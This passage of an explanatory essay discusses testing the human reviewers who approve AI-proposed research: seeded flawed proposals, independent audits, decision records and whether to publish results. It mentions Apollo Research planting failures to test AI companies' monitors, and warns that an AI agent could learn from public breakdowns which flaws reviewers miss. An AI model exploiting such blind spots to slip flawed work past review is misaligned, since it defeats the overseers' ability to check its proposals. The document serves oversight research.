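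A different person should draw the auditors at random from a pool that the laboratory doesn't control, and the auditors need the right to see the files. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far, the company redacted most of the decisive evidence. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety was also dropped midway. Independent auditors would be of limited use to an approving body if the laboratory could restrict them in this way.

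### Careers and publication

Individual scores are usually too uncertain to decide anyone's pay or promotion. If ten people shared the 2,000 proposals, each would see four seeds a year. Even if all ten had a true hit rate of 70 percent, the chance that at least one of them missed all four would be about 8 percent. A reviewer who misses all four should be tested with more seeds before anyone draws a conclusion.

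Penalties could also discourage the behaviour the organisation wants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overriding an AI system should not harm a reviewer's career, even where managers measure throughput. The organisation could reasonably use scores to guide training, workload and the choice of who reviews what, and reserve discipline for conduct. Someone who repeatedly approves files without opening them, and has no explanation, has done something wrong whatever their hit rate. But if a reviewer names the flaws and a manager overturns every refusal, the organisation should look at the manager, because the reviewer is not at fault.

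An organisation should publish its counts of seeds, controls, hits and false alarms, with confidence intervals. It should also publish the audit results, the number of sampled proposals it could not audit and who held the seeds. The number of proposals that people approved is much less useful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly points out that, in software, the amount of code subject to human approval doesn't show whether the approval step changed any decisions.

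In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) regard the overall results of companies' oversight tests as less sensitive than breakdowns that reveal particular ways to get past oversight. They also warn that organisations with good results may share them selectively. Companies would reduce that selection if they committed to publishing results before the year began. They could give the breakdown by type of flaw to a regulator in confidence, because an AI agent might read a public version and learn which flaws reviewers miss.

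### The decision record

Much of the data could come from notes that researchers keep anyway. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, 3 December 2026), Trattner points out that journals ask researchers to disclose AI use, but not which choices the AI shaped. Trattner proposes a short record, kept during the work, that would let others check those choices, including the choice of what to study.

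Few papers now contain this information. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* reviewed 547 environmental science papers that used language models and found that they routinely named the model but almost never recorded which of its suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised.

Other papers suggest what such a record might contain. In *TRACE* (2026), researchers see a list of the choices an agent made, such as dropping a citation or reordering two hypotheses, and then accept or refuse its work in their own name and words. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) requires a reason for each rejection, so that rejected ideas don't return later. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent saves its plans and choice of topic before the experiments begin, in files where earlier entries can't be changed.

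An organisation that measures its reviewers could get modification rates from a record like this with little extra work. The record would also preserve the AI suggestions that people rejected, which a list of approved proposals leaves out. If researchers write down their own view before they see the AI's, the record also shows how often they change their minds.

A decision record can't prove that review was substantive. An AI model can write the reasons in it, and a person can sincerely write them after being swayed by something else, as grant reviewers did when they saw invented scores. The record also covers only the proposal that people saw, so it can't show whether they would have stopped a flawed version. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026), which describes an automatic version of such a record, doesn't claim that keeping it improves the research.

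### No known adopters

No laboratory, funder or regulator seems to have adopted these measures for research that AI proposes. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) still lists the duty to monitor and audit such agents as a topic for future research.

AI companies have tested their automated monitors more than their human reviewers. Apollo Research planted failures of varying severity in records of real agents' work to see what the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, report that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers who come after those monitors. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

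Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to develop a reporting standard. Among other measures, they suggest reporting the share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that people override when a company has reserved the decision for humans. This is the most direct proposal for a seeded test of approvals, but as described it does not include unflawed proposals as controls.

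An experiment in social science has a similar gap. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts judged 280 runs of AI-assisted research without knowing how each had been set up. If the person in charge refused to approve a study because of a design flaw, the run counted as a success. This suits a test of whether bad research gets out, but someone who refused everything would look perfect on that score alone.

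### The case against measuring reviewers

The organisation could spend the programme's 2,424 hours on reviewing instead, which would give each proposal about 100 minutes rather than 30, but the extra time wouldn't guarantee better review. The *BMJ*'s reviewers spent nearly two hours on each paper and still missed most of the planted errors, and without seeds or audits the organisation wouldn't know whether the extra time had helped.

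Whether the programme is worth the time depends on how much would be lost if a flawed proposal were approved. A four-month project like those that Baig and colleagues described takes about 530 hours of one researcher's time, so the programme takes as many hours as four or five such projects. If it led to changes that stopped five more flawed projects a year, it would save roughly as much time as it used. It would make no sense for experiments that cost a few dollars each and do no harm if they fail. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that when an AI takes many actions within safe limits, auditing a sample will catch more errors than asking a person to approve each one. Nobody has tested this prediction, but if it is right, an organisation could drop individual approval for cheap, reversible experiments and measure only the reviewers of other proposals. It could also run the full audit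 every few years and spend about 700 hours a year on the other measures.

A second objection is that the programme would make reviewers feel like suspects. Some would leave, and those who stayed might write defensive comments instead of honest ones. Getting reviewers' consent first and banning the use of scores to set pay would help, though probably not with everyone. The measures can also help reviewers by showing that the queue had doubled before a bad approval, or that the director had overruled a correct refusal. Without that evidence, a manager who hears about the approval will probably blame the reviewer.

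The hardest objection to answer is that the programme measures what is easy to measure. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) examines ten common criteria for judging papers and finds that only one, whether the report is complete, has a fairly reliable right answer at the time of the decision. It classes soundness and ethics as partly checkable, and novelty and importance as not checkable. Seeds work best for flaws with a clear right answer, such as a missing control group. Reviewers who know this may concentrate on those flaws and spend less time asking whether the research is worth doing.

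Seeds that breach a written priority cover this gap only for aims that somebody has written down. For other judgements, Wang and colleagues suggest that a second person check whether the evidence supports the reviewer's reasons before the judgement can influence the decision. That check doesn't require anyone to know whether a proposal is important. It can catch a reviewer who calls a plan "highly novel" without naming any earlier work, though a well-argued judgement could pass and still be wrong.
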